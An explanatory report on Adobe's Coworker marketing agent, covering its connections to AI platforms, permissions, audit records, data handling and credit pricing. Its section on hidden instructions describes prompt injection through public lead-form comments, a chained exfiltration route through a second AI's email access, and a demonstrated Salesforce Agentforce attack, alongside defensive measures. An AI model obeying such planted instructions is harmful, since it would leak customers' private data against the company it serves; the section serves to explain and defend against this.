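The Gateway made the applications' own tools available to the AI platform. ChatGPT's model would presumably have had separate tools for tasks such as searching audiences and running a report, and chosen among them itself. Adobe says that in Coworker for AI platforms, the AI platform serves as the chat interface while Coworker "does the work in the background". That would mean Adobe has moved the planning from the AI platform's model to its own agent, unless it only renamed the Gateway, in which case the platform's model may still do much of the planning.

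Customers can get a fair idea of which design is in use by asking the AI platform to list its Adobe tools. A long list of specific functions would suggest the older design. A general tool for sending requests, plus a few for choosing the organisation and data, would suggest that Coworker does the planning. The Claude directory entry titled *Adobe CX Enterprise Coworker* has this second set of tools, but it may still connect to Marketing Agent.

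### Setting up the connection

Before anyone can connect an AI platform, the company needs access to Coworker from Adobe. It also needs Adobe Experience Platform and at least one of Real-Time CDP, Journey Optimizer and Customer Journey Analytics. An administrator of the AI platform then usually has to approve Coworker for the organisation. In a large company, the administrator who manages ChatGPT or Claude for all employees may work in a different department from the one who manages the marketing software.

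Each user then signs in with an Adobe account through OAuth, which lets one program act on a user's behalf in another program without receiving the user's password. Coworker inherits the user's Adobe permissions, so no one has to set up separate permissions for ChatGPT.

People with access to more than one Adobe organisation, such as agency employees who work for several clients, have to choose one when they sign in. Adobe says choosing the wrong one is the most common cause of sign-in errors. A connection works with only one organisation at a time. To switch, the user disconnects the server, signs out of Adobe in the browser and connects again.

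**ChatGPT.** Adobe recommends looking first for a ready-made connection in its AI Registry, a catalogue of its tools for AI platforms. If there isn't one, it suggests that the company's ChatGPT administrator add the Adobe server for everyone. Users can also add a server themselves by turning on Developer mode in the security settings, entering the server's address on the Plugins page and accepting the terms. In Adobe's ChatGPT tutorial, users must tick a box to confirm that they understand and want to continue before adding a custom server.

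In Claude, users can choose a ready-made connector or add a custom one by entering the server's address. In an enterprise account, only an owner, the most senior type of administrator, can add a connector by address. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide*, which covers Anthropic's agent for office work, says administrators can't limit a connector to one group. Enabling Coworker in Claude for the marketing team would therefore offer it to the whole company, although employees would still need their own Adobe access to use it.

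In **Microsoft 365 Copilot**, Coworker is listed as an agent. In Adobe's *1.2.4 CX Enterprise Coworker with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the user opens Copilot in Microsoft Teams, searches for Coworker under "More agents" and adds it. The user then types "login", signs in to Adobe in the browser, copies a number and pastes it into the chat. Companies that build their own agents in Copilot Studio can connect them to Adobe's MCP servers. Those connections go through Microsoft's Power Platform, so the company's existing rules against data leaks apply to them.

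**Gemini Enterprise.** Adobe's overview of MCP servers has no separate steps for this platform. The general requirements still apply, including the Adobe sign-in.

**Databricks Genie** seems to require more technical work. *Bridging data science and marketing*, an undated Databricks blog post by Fenton, Zuckerberg and Yuan, describes an "upcoming" beta of Coworker for the Databricks Marketplace, where customers find data and software. Developers could use it to build a supervisor agent that divides a question between Genie and Coworker. For example, Genie could search a company's sales records for customers who had bought something, while Coworker retrieved the campaigns they had received.

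Someone has to build and test such an agent before an analyst can use it, whereas adding Coworker to Copilot takes a few clicks. The post is also unclear about timing, because it ends with an invitation for customers to get started in the Marketplace "today". It may describe an earlier stage of the link that Adobe announced in November, and Adobe may have since made a simpler connection available.

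### The CitiSignal session

Adobe's tutorial for ChatGPT Enterprise shows what users do once the connection works. In its example, CitiSignal, a fictional telecoms company, wants to know how demand for its services has changed since a rollout in New York. The user types short requests and gets a new audience and a report on an existing journey.

The user first sets the context Coworker needs by asking for a list of sandboxes and switching to one called One Adobe, then lists the data views and selects one. A data view determines which data an analytics report uses and how the report defines a purchase or a visit, for example. Choosing the wrong one could produce a plausible answer with the wrong numbers.

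The user then asks for purchases over the last two months by main category (mobile, landline, internet, TV and fibre). They follow up by asking for fibre purchases by week, to see whether sales rose after a promotion or follow a seasonal pattern. Two months is too short to show much about seasons, so a comparison with the same weeks a year earlier would be more useful.

The tutorial's next hypothesis is that a customer's favourite genre of film or television predicts whether they will upgrade to faster broadband. The user asks which field stores the preferred genre, and Coworker finds `favouriteGenre` among the customers' media preferences. The user then asks for purchases by preferred genre without naming the field, so the earlier lookup mainly helps the user check that Coworker has used the right data.

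Adobe then writes that "there's a correlation" between using a lot of data and preferring science fiction or fantasy. The session doesn't test this, because no earlier request covers how much anyone downloads. The claim also differs from the original idea, which was about broadband upgrades.

The list of purchases by genre doesn't test the original idea either. It covers every kind of purchase, including mobile and TV, and popular genres will have more purchases because more customers prefer them. Suppose CitiSignal has 100,000 customers, 30,000 of whom prefer science fiction or fantasy, and 10% of customers in every group buy something. The report would show 3,000 purchases by science fiction and fantasy fans, even though they are no more likely to buy than anyone else. A proper test would compare the share of customers in each genre who upgraded. To check the claim about downloads, the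 user would compare the share of heavy downloaders in each group.

The user nevertheless asks Coworker to create an audience of people who download more than 2,000 GB a month on average (about 67 GB a day) and prefer science fiction or fantasy. This leaves out heavy downloaders who prefer sport or drama. If people want faster broadband because they download a lot, the genre condition needlessly removes likely buyers. It could still be useful if CitiSignal planned an advertisement with a science fiction theme. The request also doesn't exclude people who already have fibre.

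Creating the audience takes several confirmations. ChatGPT asks for permission, and the user selects "Allow once". If similar audiences already exist, the user sees a message about them and chooses to create a new draft anyway. The user then grants the required permissions and selects "Allow once" again. To publish the audience so that others can use it, the user must select "Allow once" and grant permissions another time.

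These prompts fit the MCP recommendation that a person should be able to refuse a tool call. The warning about similar audiences matches the duplicate check that Adobe advertises. It is more informative than a general request for permission, and could prevent a marketing team from creating five slightly different audiences of heavy downloaders.

The Copilot tutorial uses almost the same session, but its written steps don't include any permission prompts. It also adds steps for using the new audience in advertising. The user asks which destinations (outside systems to which Adobe can send customer data) exist and tells Coworker to activate the audience to Meta. The request includes a technical setting, `customer_file_source`, which specifies where the advertiser obtained the customers' details. Users still need some specialist knowledge, even when they give instructions in plain language.

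Both tutorials end with the user listing journeys, opening the details of one called "CitiSignal - Fiber Max Launch Promotion" and asking for a fall-out report. The report shows how many people continue from each step to the next, which can reveal a broken condition or an email that few people open.

A large drop can be intentional. If 10,000 people enter the journey and 4,000 leave at a check for whether fibre is available at their address, the journey is working as planned. The user has to know what each step is for before deciding whether to change it. Both tutorials end with the report, and neither adds the new audience to the journey.

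## What can Coworker see and change, and what can go wrong?

Coworker works with the Adobe permissions of the person using it. Adobe tells customers that Coworker doesn't change anyone's permissions, so users "can only take actions they are already permitted to take". Two colleagues who type the same request can therefore get different results. For example, one may be able to publish an audience that the other can only view.

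This should stop employees from using Coworker to reach data they aren't allowed to access. It gives much less protection when an employee has the right permissions but Coworker misunderstands the request, reads the wrong data or follows instructions that an outsider has planted in the data.

### How the permissions fit together

Employees can use Coworker only with the Adobe products their company licenses. If a company doesn't license Journey Optimizer, for example, its employees can't use Coworker to edit journeys there, whatever their roles. The CX Coworker Gateway, the single connection Adobe offered in August, showed each user only the tools that both the company and the user were entitled to use.

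Within that limit, the company's administrators decide who can use Coworker and what each person can read or change in the applications behind it. Adobe says some users can have read-only access to certain data while others can also edit it. In Marketo Engage, a company can hide individual fields, such as the phone number, in the record of a lead (a potential buyer, often someone who has filled in a form). Adobe's *CX Enterprise Coworker for Marketo Engage data information sheet* says a user who can't see a field in Marketo Engage can't get it from the Coworker version either.

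When the user signs in through OAuth, the AI platform gets the same access. Security then depends on Adobe's server, because MCP specifies how programs communicate but doesn't enforce sign-in or access rules. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out this gap and recommends giving an agent access only to the specific records it needs.

Coworker can access whatever the user can access, which is often more than the task requires. Someone who moved from campaign management to event planning two years ago may still have permission to edit journeys. In Journey Optimizer, they would have to find the right screen and know how to use it, but with Coworker they only have to ask. Companies therefore have good reason to remove old permissions before they turn Coworker on.

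Companies may find it hard to give the AI less access than the person using it. Adobe required Gateway users to have a separate "MCP Access" permission for its two analytics applications, so a company could let an analyst open reports in Adobe's interface but not query them from ChatGPT. Adobe says Coworker for AI platforms has no separate permissions setup. It also says a user's access depends partly on what the company has granted in Coworker itself, so administrators may be able to set stricter limits there.

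The AI platform adds its own checks, which Adobe doesn't control. ChatGPT asks for permission before it creates an audience, as in the CitiSignal session, and Microsoft applies a company's data-loss rules to agents built in Copilot Studio. Adobe says in its guide to Workfront's separate MCP server that most platforms ask users to confirm actions, especially deletions, but that this depends on the platform.

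New restrictions may not apply immediately. Adobe's *Privacy, Security, and Governance in AI Assistant* warns that Coworker's predecessor could take up to 24 hours to apply a new access policy, during which people could still reach the restricted data. Adobe hasn't said whether Coworker has the same delay. A delay would matter most when a company needs to restrict data quickly, for example after discovering that a field contains medical information.

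### Access to individual customers

Unlike Adobe's earlier agent for audience questions, the Marketo Engage version of Coworker reads individual profiles. It can look through a person's field values and activity history to explain why they didn't qualify for a campaign. It can also import names, email addresses and phone numbers from a list and merge the duplicates.

Many other jobs in Marketo Engage, such as translating an email or checking whether campaigns follow the company's naming rules, need no personal data. Adobe says it sends the language model only what each request requires. A company that is uneasy about lead data can use Marketo Engage's roles to block the investigative functions and keep the rest.

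Users can make some large changes through Coworker. The functions Adobe lists include bulk operations in Marketo Engage, which can alter many records at once, and running scripts in Campaign Classic, an older Adobe program for managing campaigns. A script can do almost anything its author has permission to do, so an administrator may want to check those permissions first.

### What Adobe and the AI platforms record

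If an audience turns out to be wrong, the company will want to know who asked for it and what Coworker did. Coworker Chat saves past conversations, and its most detailed view shows every query and file Coworker used. Users can search and delete these conversations. Adobe doesn't say in its user guide whether administrators can read an employee's chats, or whether the company keeps a copy of deleted ones. Adobe also advertises a searchable log of actions and approvals, which would be more useful for an investigation, but it doesn't explain in the guide how to open the log.

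The records differ across Adobe's related products. Marketing Agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps its chat history on Microsoft's side, for 28 days by default, according to Adobe's April security fact sheet (Adobe, 2026).

| Product | Record | Who can see it, according to Adobe |
|---|---|---|
| Coworker Chat | Past conversations, with queries and files used | The user |
| Coworker for Marketo Engage | Conversation and audit history | People reviewing the work in Marketo Engage |
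| AI Assistant, the predecessor | Log of interactions, kept for 30 days | The user |
| Marketing Agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompts and responses, 28 days by default | The user, through Copilot |
| Workfront's MCP server | No prompts or responses | The AI platform's provider controls who can see conversations |

A request from ChatGPT is harder to reconstruct. If a user asks for lapsed customers in Spain and ChatGPT's model drops "in Spain" when it passes the request on, Adobe's records would presumably show a correct answer to a request for all lapsed customers. Only the ChatGPT conversation would show where the mistake happened, so the company would need to check both records before either one expired.

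### Answers from the wrong data

Coworker can query its data correctly and still give a wrong answer if that data doesn't fit the question. A test sandbox, for example, might contain 2,000 invented customers or a copy of last year's data. A marketer who asks there how many people bought skis could get a useless number, and might not notice without already knowing roughly what the figure should be.

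Choosing the wrong organisation can be worse. An agency employee who works for two competing retailers may have permission to see both companies' data. If the connection is still signed in to the first retailer, a report meant for the second could contain the first retailer's sales figures. Adobe's permission check wouldn't stop this, because the employee is allowed to see both.

Missing permissions can also produce a misleading answer. Adobe tells users to check their access if a request "fails or returns no results", so a user without access may get an empty table instead of an error message. An analyst who can't see the French dataset might then wrongly conclude that no French customers match a rule.

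Vague requests cause similar problems. The AI platform may pick the wrong Workfront project if two have similar names. It may also reuse figures from earlier in the conversation even if the data has since changed. Adobe suggests asking explicitly for the latest data and using exact names, IDs or dates. Even then, Workfront's reporting figures can be about 15 minutes behind.

Adobe's own interface shows the current organisation and sandbox in the bottom left corner, and Adobe's *UI guide* tells users to confirm them before they begin. Users can also type a plus sign to pick the exact dataset or journey they mean. If they doubt an answer, they can open the detailed view and read the queries.

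These checks are less convenient in ChatGPT, where a person returning to an old chat has to remember to ask which sandbox is active. The detailed view is a control in Adobe's interface, and Adobe's ChatGPT tutorial doesn't include an equivalent. An equivalent would mainly help people who can read database queries, and many marketers use Coworker because they can't read them.

### Harmful actions that the user is allowed to take

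Suppose a retailer wants to send a £10 voucher to 50,000 customers who have not ordered for 90 days. Coworker gets the condition backwards and selects 600,000 people who have ordered in the last 90 days. A marketer with permission to publish audiences glances at the name, "90-day voucher", and approves the audience. A live journey starts emailing them. If 5% of the recipients use the voucher, it costs the retailer £300,000, mostly for purchases they might have made anyway.

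The permission system has worked correctly at every step. Several other safeguards could have caught the mistake:

- **Drafts.** The separate publishing step leaves time to check the audience's size, which in the example is twelve times what it should be.
- **Plan mode.** Coworker would have described its steps and waited. The marketer could have noticed the reversed condition, provided that the plan spelled it out.
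- **Approval workflows.** During setup with Adobe, the retailer could have asked for a rule that a second person must approve any audience above 100,000.
- **Separate roles.** One employee could have permission to build audiences and another to publish them.

The last two are stronger because they involve someone who didn't make the original request. Permission prompts are weaker because clicking "Allow once" confirms that the user wants an audience published but doesn't check whether it contains the right people. A busy marketer who has approved thirty harmless requests is also unlikely to read the next one very carefully.

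Plan mode is optional, and users turn it on in Adobe's interface. Adobe says everything in Coworker is available through an AI platform, so a ChatGPT user can presumably ask for a plan first. But that request is less reliable than a setting that makes the model wait. Companies that need stronger control could have employees do sensitive work in Adobe's interface and use ChatGPT for questions.

Stopping Coworker partway may not undo what it has done. Users can interrupt a response in Coworker Chat, but they can't recall an email that has reached a customer. Adobe also warns that deleting a Workfront project through an AI platform has the same effect as deleting it in Workfront.

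The customer carries most of the responsibility for these mistakes. Adobe's *PSLT* (2026), the licence terms specific to Coworker, makes the customer "solely responsible" for configuring and authorising the agent, including its access to customer data. The terms class an agent's actions as "Outputs", the same category as AI-generated text or images, so the customer's existing responsibilities for Outputs also cover what the agent does. In the voucher example, the retailer would probably have to bear the £300,000 loss itself.

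The terms also cover outside technology a customer connects to Coworker. They don't name ChatGPT or Claude, but the definition includes third-party applications and models, so it seems broad enough to cover both. The customer is responsible for the security of that technology and for any data loss it causes. Adobe may cut off a connection it reasonably considers a security risk, with notice "where practicable". A company that relies on Coworker in ChatGPT every day should therefore have another way to do the work.

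Users have even less protection with features that Adobe labels as beta or early access. Adobe provides these without a warranty and accepts no liability for what they produce. Finished and unfinished features often appear in the same Adobe product, so users need to check for the label before relying on a feature for a live campaign.

### Instructions hidden in customer data

Prompt injection means giving an AI instructions by putting them in text it will read. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved data as one stream of text. The model usually treats the data as something to analyse, but it may follow a sentence in the data that looks like an instruction. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* attributes this partly to developers designing language models to be helpful and adaptable.

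Marketing software is unusually exposed to this because companies invite strangers to put text in it. Anyone can fill in a form to download a brochure and type an instruction to an AI in the "comments" box. The text is saved in the lead's record, where an AI may read it when an employee asks for a summary of the week's new leads. The attacker doesn't need an account with the company or any contact with the employee.

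Such an attack is especially dangerous when the AI can read private data, reads text from outsiders, and has some way to send data out. Security specialists call this combination the "lethal trifecta". If one condition is missing, the attacker can do much less. For example, the attacker can't steal private data if the AI can't read it or has no way to send it out, although an AI that can't send data out might still damage records or give the user a false answer.

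Coworker can meet all three conditions, depending on how a company sets it up.

**Private data.** Coworker has this almost by definition. It works with customer data, and in Marketo Engage it reads individual leads' records.

**Text from outsiders.** The clearest example is also in Marketo Engage, where one suggested use is sorting valid leads from spam. To do this, Coworker has to read the entries a company has most reason to distrust. Connectors bring in more outside text, since a shared Slack channel or an event registration can contain messages from people the company doesn't employ.

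**A way to send data out** can be an ordinary marketing function. Coworker can activate an audience to an advertising network, and it can work with emails in Marketo Engage and web pages in Experience Manager. Users can also connect other servers to Coworker Chat, which then sends requests to them. An attacker would have to get the data to a place they can read, such as a public web page or a server they control. Sending an audience to the company's own Meta account wouldn't give them access.

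This shows that the conditions for an attack on Coworker exist, but not that an attack would succeed. Adobe may filter retrieved text, block certain combinations of tools or use a model that is good at ignoring planted instructions. Adobe says its content filters for Marketing Agent check whether the user's prompt follows its rules and screen the model's input and output for harmful content. Those filters seem designed mainly to catch offensive or prohibited material, so they may miss a planted instruction that is politely worded.

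Using Coworker inside ChatGPT or Claude adds a second model that can be misled. If a lead's comment contains a planted instruction, Coworker might quote it in its answer, and ChatGPT's model would then read it. If the employee has also connected ChatGPT to email, the model could follow the instruction and email out private data from Adobe. Adobe can't see the employee's other connections, and OpenAI doesn't know which fields in an Adobe record came from a public form, so only the company using both products can judge the risk of combining them.

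The security firm Noma Security demonstrated a similar attack on Agentforce, an agent product from Salesforce, which competes with Adobe in marketing software. Instructions entered in a public lead form could make the agent send out customer records when an employee later asked about the lead. The agent could send the data to a web address that Salesforce's software still trusted even though its registration had expired. Salesforce closed the weakness in September 2025 by restricting the addresses its agents can contact.

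That fix removed the route for data to leave, which is often easier than teaching a model to recognise every hostile instruction. Coworker's customers can take similar precautions by not giving publishing and email rights to people who mainly analyse leads, and by asking employees not to use Coworker and unrelated tools in the same chat. Read-only access stops an injected instruction from changing Adobe data, but an AI that can read a customer list may still be able to pass it to another tool.

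Permission prompts may also help employees spot an attack, because someone who asked for a summary should be suspicious of a request to send an email. The prompts work best when the platform shows the full content of the action. If it shows only that Claude is about to use a search tool, the employee may not notice that the search terms contain someone's phone number.

Plugins and skills deserve the same caution. Coworker Chat lets users install skills from new sources, and Coworker is designed to follow a skill's instructions. By default, no credentials are sent to a new server, which suits public services but doesn't help the user find out who runs them. Adobe's guide doesn't say whether an administrator has to approve these additions, and the licence terms make customers responsible for testing their own modifications before using them on live work.

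Adobe's user guides and licence terms for Coworker do not mention any security incident involving the product. Companies rarely disclose incidents in such documents, so some may still have occurred.

### Customer data in the AI platform's chat

Customer data can leave Adobe's systems without an attack. When a marketer asks ChatGPT for a list of customers and Coworker returns it, the list becomes part of a ChatGPT conversation, and OpenAI then holds a copy of the data as well as Adobe.

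Adobe says the AI platform's provider has access to the Workfront data that a user works with through the MCP server, and that Workfront has no control over how the provider handles it. This statement covers only Workfront's separate server, but the same reasoning applies to Coworker, since its answers have to reach the platform's chat window.

Adobe makes firmer promises about how it handles data itself. For Marketing Agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, it says it encrypts data in storage and in transit, and doesn't use customer data to train or fine-tune large language models. It does fine-tune some internal models with data it describes as "customer-agnostic". Microsoft's policies govern any processing and storage on Microsoft's side.

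The information sheet for Marketo Engage is more specific about the models but slightly less complete about training. Adobe names OpenAI's GPT-4.1, used through Microsoft's Azure service, and Anthropic's Claude, used through Amazon's cloud. In the sheet, Adobe says it doesn't use customers' data to train or fine-tune the Azure OpenAI models for this service, but it doesn't give the same assurance for Claude. Adobe may have overlooked this when it added the second supplier, but a customer could reasonably ask for it in writing.

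These promises don't cover conversations in outside chat apps such as Claude. When a marketer uses the Marketo Engage version of Coworker inside Adobe's software, Claude may process the request under Adobe's contract with its supplier. If the same marketer opens Claude and connects it to Coworker, Anthropic also handles the conversation under the employer's agreement with Anthropic. Even if Claude is used in both cases, different contracts govern how long the data can be kept and how it can be used.

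A company that uses Coworker on all five platforms therefore has to check the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Databricks. It needs to know whether each provider trains models on conversations, how long and in which countries it stores them, and whether its staff can read them. The answers can depend on the type of account as well as the provider. Since ChatGPT users can add Adobe's server to their own accounts, the company should also decide which accounts employees may use.

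Consent is harder to enforce once data has been copied. According to Adobe, the consent rules that Coworker inherits apply when it builds an audience. If an employee instead asks for a table of recent buyers in ChatGPT for a sales report, those rules have no effect on the table, and a colleague could later copy the addresses into another email program.

Copies also make deletion harder. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people require a company to erase their personal data in many cases. Removing someone from Adobe Experience Platform would not by itself remove their name from an employee's old chats. The company needs to be able to find those chats or have the AI platform delete chats after a short period, but deleting them that soon would conflict with keeping them as a record of who asked for what.

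The licence terms also require Adobe's customers to have all the rights and consents they need to exchange data between Coworker and the technology they connect to it. A European retailer should probably check its contract with the AI provider and its privacy notice before its marketers start using Coworker on that provider's platform. If the notice mentions only Adobe, the retailer may have to update it.

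Hospitals, banks and public bodies have more to check. Adobe says the old AI Assistant is ready for use under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, when a customer also has its Healthcare Shield product. Adobe makes no such statement in the Marketo Engage sheet, where it says the current release has no special features for healthcare, financial services, government or defence. An approval for one Adobe assistant may not apply to its successor, and it wouldn't cover ChatGPT or Claude.

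The simplest way to limit the exposure is to ask for less data. Most of the questions in Adobe's tutorials can be answered with totals alone, such as fibre purchases by week, and a total for a large group reveals little about any one customer. A marketer can also have Coworker build an audience inside Adobe and report only its size to the chat. The names then stay in Adobe's systems, where the company's access and consent rules still apply.

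## What does Coworker cost, and who can use it?

Adobe has not published a price for Coworker. It sells companies AI Credits, which it uses to meter its business AI features, and each prompt in Coworker Chat currently uses 25 credits. The price of a credit depends on the customer's contract. Companies that want to use Coworker inside ChatGPT or Claude also need several other licences.

### Who qualifies

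Adobe requires customers who use Coworker from an outside AI platform to have Coworker itself, Adobe Experience Platform and at least one of Real-Time CDP, Journey Optimizer and Customer Journey Analytics. Customers pay for the AI platform separately, under their own contract with OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider.

These requirements rule out some companies that can use Coworker in Adobe's own interface. Adobe says Coworker Chat is available in eight applications, including Marketo Engage, Workfront and Experience Manager. A company that licenses only Marketo Engage could therefore use Coworker there but not qualify to use it from Claude. It could still connect Claude to Marketo Engage's separate MCP server.

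Companies license Coworker Chat through their Adobe account team and can't buy it online. Adobe's support or consulting staff then configure the software and connect it to the company's applications. Adobe doesn't say whether it charges for this work. For some existing customers that it has chosen for a trial, Adobe turns Coworker on itself and notifies their employees.

Customers also have to keep paying for the applications that Coworker works with, even if their marketers do all their work in ChatGPT. Under the product description that took effect on 30 July 2026, Adobe may end a customer's access to Coworker for an application as soon as the customer's licence for that application ends. A retailer that gave up Journey Optimizer but kept Customer Journey Analytics might still be able to ask Coworker for sales reports, but not to build a journey.

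In June, Adobe said it would sell Coworker as "a standalone solution or add-on". Under the July terms, Coworker Chat is an add-on. "Standalone" better describes Coworker for teams, which small teams can use without any other Adobe application.

### What 25 credits buy

Adobe charges by the Input, which is one prompt entered in Coworker Chat. Each Input costs 25 credits, whether it is a short question or a request to build a whole journey. The rate applies "for a limited time only", and Adobe can change it at any time. Adobe's *AI credits consumption*, the rate table for its business AI features, still listed that rate in late November.

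Adobe offers some customers a one-time trial of 10,000 credits, enough for 400 Inputs. A team of 20 people who each enter 10 Inputs a day would use 5,000 credits a day and finish the trial in two days. Over a year of 240 working days, the team would need 1.2 million credits.

Without a public price, outsiders can't turn these figures into a budget. The product page tells interested companies to contact an Adobe representative, and the June release mentions an "introductory price" but gives no amount. At a hypothetical negotiated price of one US cent per credit, each Input would cost 25 cents and the 20-person team would spend $12,000 a year. A company with a real quote can do the same calculation, but it also needs to know how long Adobe will keep the rate at 25 credits per Input.

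According to Adobe's *Your always-on AI‑powered teammate*, a standard rate card will later replace the introductory rate. Adobe hasn't published that rate card, but its pricing may resemble that of Adobe's older agents, which are billed by the job at higher rates for more complex work.

| Request to an older Adobe agent | Estimated credits |
|---|---|
| Explain why a journey isn't triggering | 0 |
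| Find images for a campaign | 5 |
| Open a support ticket | 10 |
| List the five largest audiences | 25 |
| Show revenue by region | 25 |
| Analyse where people drop out of a journey | 50 |
| Change the headline on a web page | 50 |
| Migrate a web page | 100 |

The flat charge makes simple requests more expensive than at these rates, and complex ones cheaper. Finding an image costs five times as much, while analysing a journey costs half as much if Coworker can do it in one Input. Adobe is gradually moving customers from the older agents to Coworker, so a team that mostly asks how Adobe's products work could start paying for answers that used to be free. If the standard rate card brings back charging by the job, costs would probably rise most for teams that use Coworker for large tasks.

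The flat rate also encourages people to put more into each prompt. An analyst could ask for sales by category and weekly fibre sales together and pay 25 credits instead of 50. That works well for reports, which the analyst can check before using. Asking Coworker to create an audience, publish it and add it to a journey in one prompt is riskier, because the user has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

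Mistakes cost credits too. If Coworker misunderstands a question, the user has already spent 25 credits and will spend another 25 on the correction.

### Counting prompts from ChatGPT

Requests from ChatGPT most likely use the same credits, at the same rate, as requests made in Coworker Chat, though Adobe has not confirmed this publicly. Adobe licenses Coworker only in credits, and its rate table has no separate rate for outside AI platforms. However, the July terms define AI Credits in terms of Inputs "in Coworker Chat", which, taken literally, doesn't cover a message typed into ChatGPT.

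What would count as one Input is less clear, because ChatGPT's model determines what to send to Adobe. Suppose a marketer asks ChatGPT to compare fibre sales in Spain, France and Italy. The model might send Coworker one request covering all three countries, or one for each. If Adobe counts every request, the same typed message could cost 25 or 75 credits. A follow-up question might cost no credits if ChatGPT can answer it from figures already in the chat.

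In Adobe's tutorial for ChatGPT Enterprise, which gives an idea of a normal session, the user types 13 prompts. These would use 325 credits if each counts as one Input, so the trial would cover 30 such sessions, with 250 credits left over. The user also clicks several approval buttons while creating and publishing an audience, but these clicks are presumably free because they aren't typed prompts.

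The first four prompts, which only list and select the sandbox and the data view, would use 100 of the session's 325 credits, or nearly a third. Adobe might not charge for them if ChatGPT can carry them out with simple tools that don't involve the agent, in which case the session would cost 225 credits. If Adobe does charge, a user who asks which sandbox is active before each change would pay for those checks too.

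A customer can check how many credits the tutorial uses by running it while nobody else is using Coworker and comparing the credit balance before and after. Administrators can see the balance in Adobe Experience Platform's licence usage dashboard. Most employees can't see it, so somebody with access would need to warn them when credits are running low.

Connecting Claude or ChatGPT directly to the separate MCP servers might avoid the charge, since Adobe's rate table doesn't list any credits for using them. Adobe could still charge for them in another way, and the AI platform would have to do more of the planning, which could increase what the company pays its provider. For a team that only wants a few reports from Customer Journey Analytics, it would be worth asking Adobe about this route before buying Coworker credits.

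### When the credits run out

The trial ends when the customer has used all 10,000 credits or buys more, whichever happens first. Unused trial credits don't carry over to a paid licence. Adobe doesn't automatically turn the trial into a paid subscription. A customer that doesn't buy after the trial keeps its other Adobe products, but Adobe may cut off its access to Coworker.

Adobe decides who gets the trial and can withdraw it for any reason. Companies that have ever licensed credits for the older agents aren't eligible. An organisation's users all get access by default and share one allowance of 400 Inputs, so one department could use it up before another has tried Coworker. To learn something from the trial, a company should probably pick a small group and a few real tasks in advance.

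Some customers have a time-limited trial instead. They can use Coworker without charge for the rest of their licence term.

The rules for paying customers are less complete. The July product description lets a customer use the number of credits in its order, but doesn't explain what happens if it uses more. Adobe's January rules for its older agents (Adobe, 2026) require customers who exceed their allowance to buy enough extra credits to cover the excess for the rest of the licence term, and allow Adobe to restrict their access if they don't. Credits are also annual and don't roll over.

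Adobe may apply similar rules to Coworker through individual contracts. A retailer that does most of its marketing before Christmas might then have to order more credits in its busiest weeks if it bought too few, or could lose the remainder at the end of the year if it bought too many. Customers who still have credits for the older agents are in a better position, because Adobe says Coworker draws on an organisation's remaining free or licensed credits.

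Adobe has also replaced its separate legal terms for Coworker with a second version, which its index of licence terms lists as effective from 11 September 2026. The first version sets rules on matters such as who is responsible for an agent's actions, but has no prices or credit rates. Those rules may have changed, so customers should check which version applies to them.

### Paying for results

Adobe described a different pricing model before Coworker went on sale. Its president, Anil Chakravarthy, told the technology publication The Information in April that CX Enterprise would have outcome-based pricing, according to PYMNTS's *Adobe Plans Outcome-Based Pricing for New AI Product Suite*. Customers would pay partly for the value the software produced, which Adobe might measure by the number of advertising campaigns its agents completed. Adobe had not disclosed the details, and it planned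 to keep subscriptions and usage charges for some other products.

"Tokens don't equate to value," Chakravarthy said. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies often charge by the number used. Adobe's credits don't count tokens, so a long prompt costs the same as a short one. But the published terms still charge for use, so a customer pays for 40 Inputs whether they lead to a finished campaign or an abandoned draft.

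Suppose two retailers each use Coworker to prepare a spring campaign. One needs 40 Inputs (1,000 credits), while the other needs 120 (3,000 credits) because Coworker keeps choosing the wrong audience. With a fixed fee per campaign, both would pay the same and Adobe would bear the cost of the extra work, so it would have a stronger financial reason to make Coworker get things right the first time. Under the current terms, Adobe sells more credits when customers have to try again, although those who do so too often may not renew.

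A fee per completed campaign would have its own problems. Adobe would earn as much from an email that sold nothing as from one that sold thousands of coats. Adobe and its customer would also have to agree on what counts as one campaign, since a retailer's offer sent in four languages could be counted as one or four.

Charging for additional sales would be closer to charging for value, but those sales would be much harder to measure because every campaign would need a comparison group. PYMNTS notes that outcome-based contracts are more complex and depend on good measurement. Outcome-based pricing began with AI for customer service, where sellers can charge for each interaction their agent completes.

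Adobe's public documents for Coworker don't include any outcome-based terms, though it may have agreed some privately with large customers or may introduce them with the standard rate card. Adobe said in its June release that customers can increase their use according to the value they see, but it charges for the use and leaves customers to judge the value. It also said it saw opportunities for "increased spend over time". Patience wrote in July that one thing to watch was whether early customers would renew and expand their contracts once the introductory credits and prices ended.

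### Free access through GenStudio and Coworker for teams

Adobe told Constantin that the free access existing GenStudio customers have had since 10 November is worldwide. The report doesn't specify whether these customers can enter unlimited Inputs or receive a fixed number of free credits, how long the offer will last, or whether new GenStudio customers will get it. Adobe's rate table had no exception for GenStudio in late November, so customers should get the limits in writing before giving a large creative department access.

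Free access to Coworker in GenStudio doesn't necessarily include access from ChatGPT. Adobe Experience Platform is one of the basic requirements for using Coworker on outside AI platforms. A company that has GenStudio but not Experience Platform can ask for new versions of an image inside Adobe's software, but would need more licences to make the same request to Coworker from Claude.

Coworker for teams is free until 31 December 2026, but only in North America. The trial began on 11 June and Adobe originally planned to end it on 1 October. Users sign up with a business email address. Existing Adobe customers get access automatically, while Adobe reviews requests from everyone else.

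This is the easiest version for a small company to try. A team of three can start with a spreadsheet of customers and can also connect Marketo Engage or HubSpot, a rival marketing program. The trial doesn't include using Coworker in ChatGPT, and the 10,000-credit trial of Coworker Chat doesn't cover Coworker for teams. Adobe has not announced a price for the product from January, so a team that builds its newsletters there this winter should keep copies elsewhere.

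## How good is the evidence that it works?

Adobe says early customers launched campaigns much faster with Coworker, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to check this. Nobody outside Adobe appears to have published a test of Coworker since it went on sale in June. Researchers have tested similar AI agents, which usually handle simple marketing tasks well and make more mistakes on longer ones.

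### Adobe's figures

Adobe said in a June blog post that some customers in its early programmes designed and approved offers 70% faster, launched campaigns 60% faster, and had 60% fewer delays in data onboarding (bringing customer data into the software that will use it).

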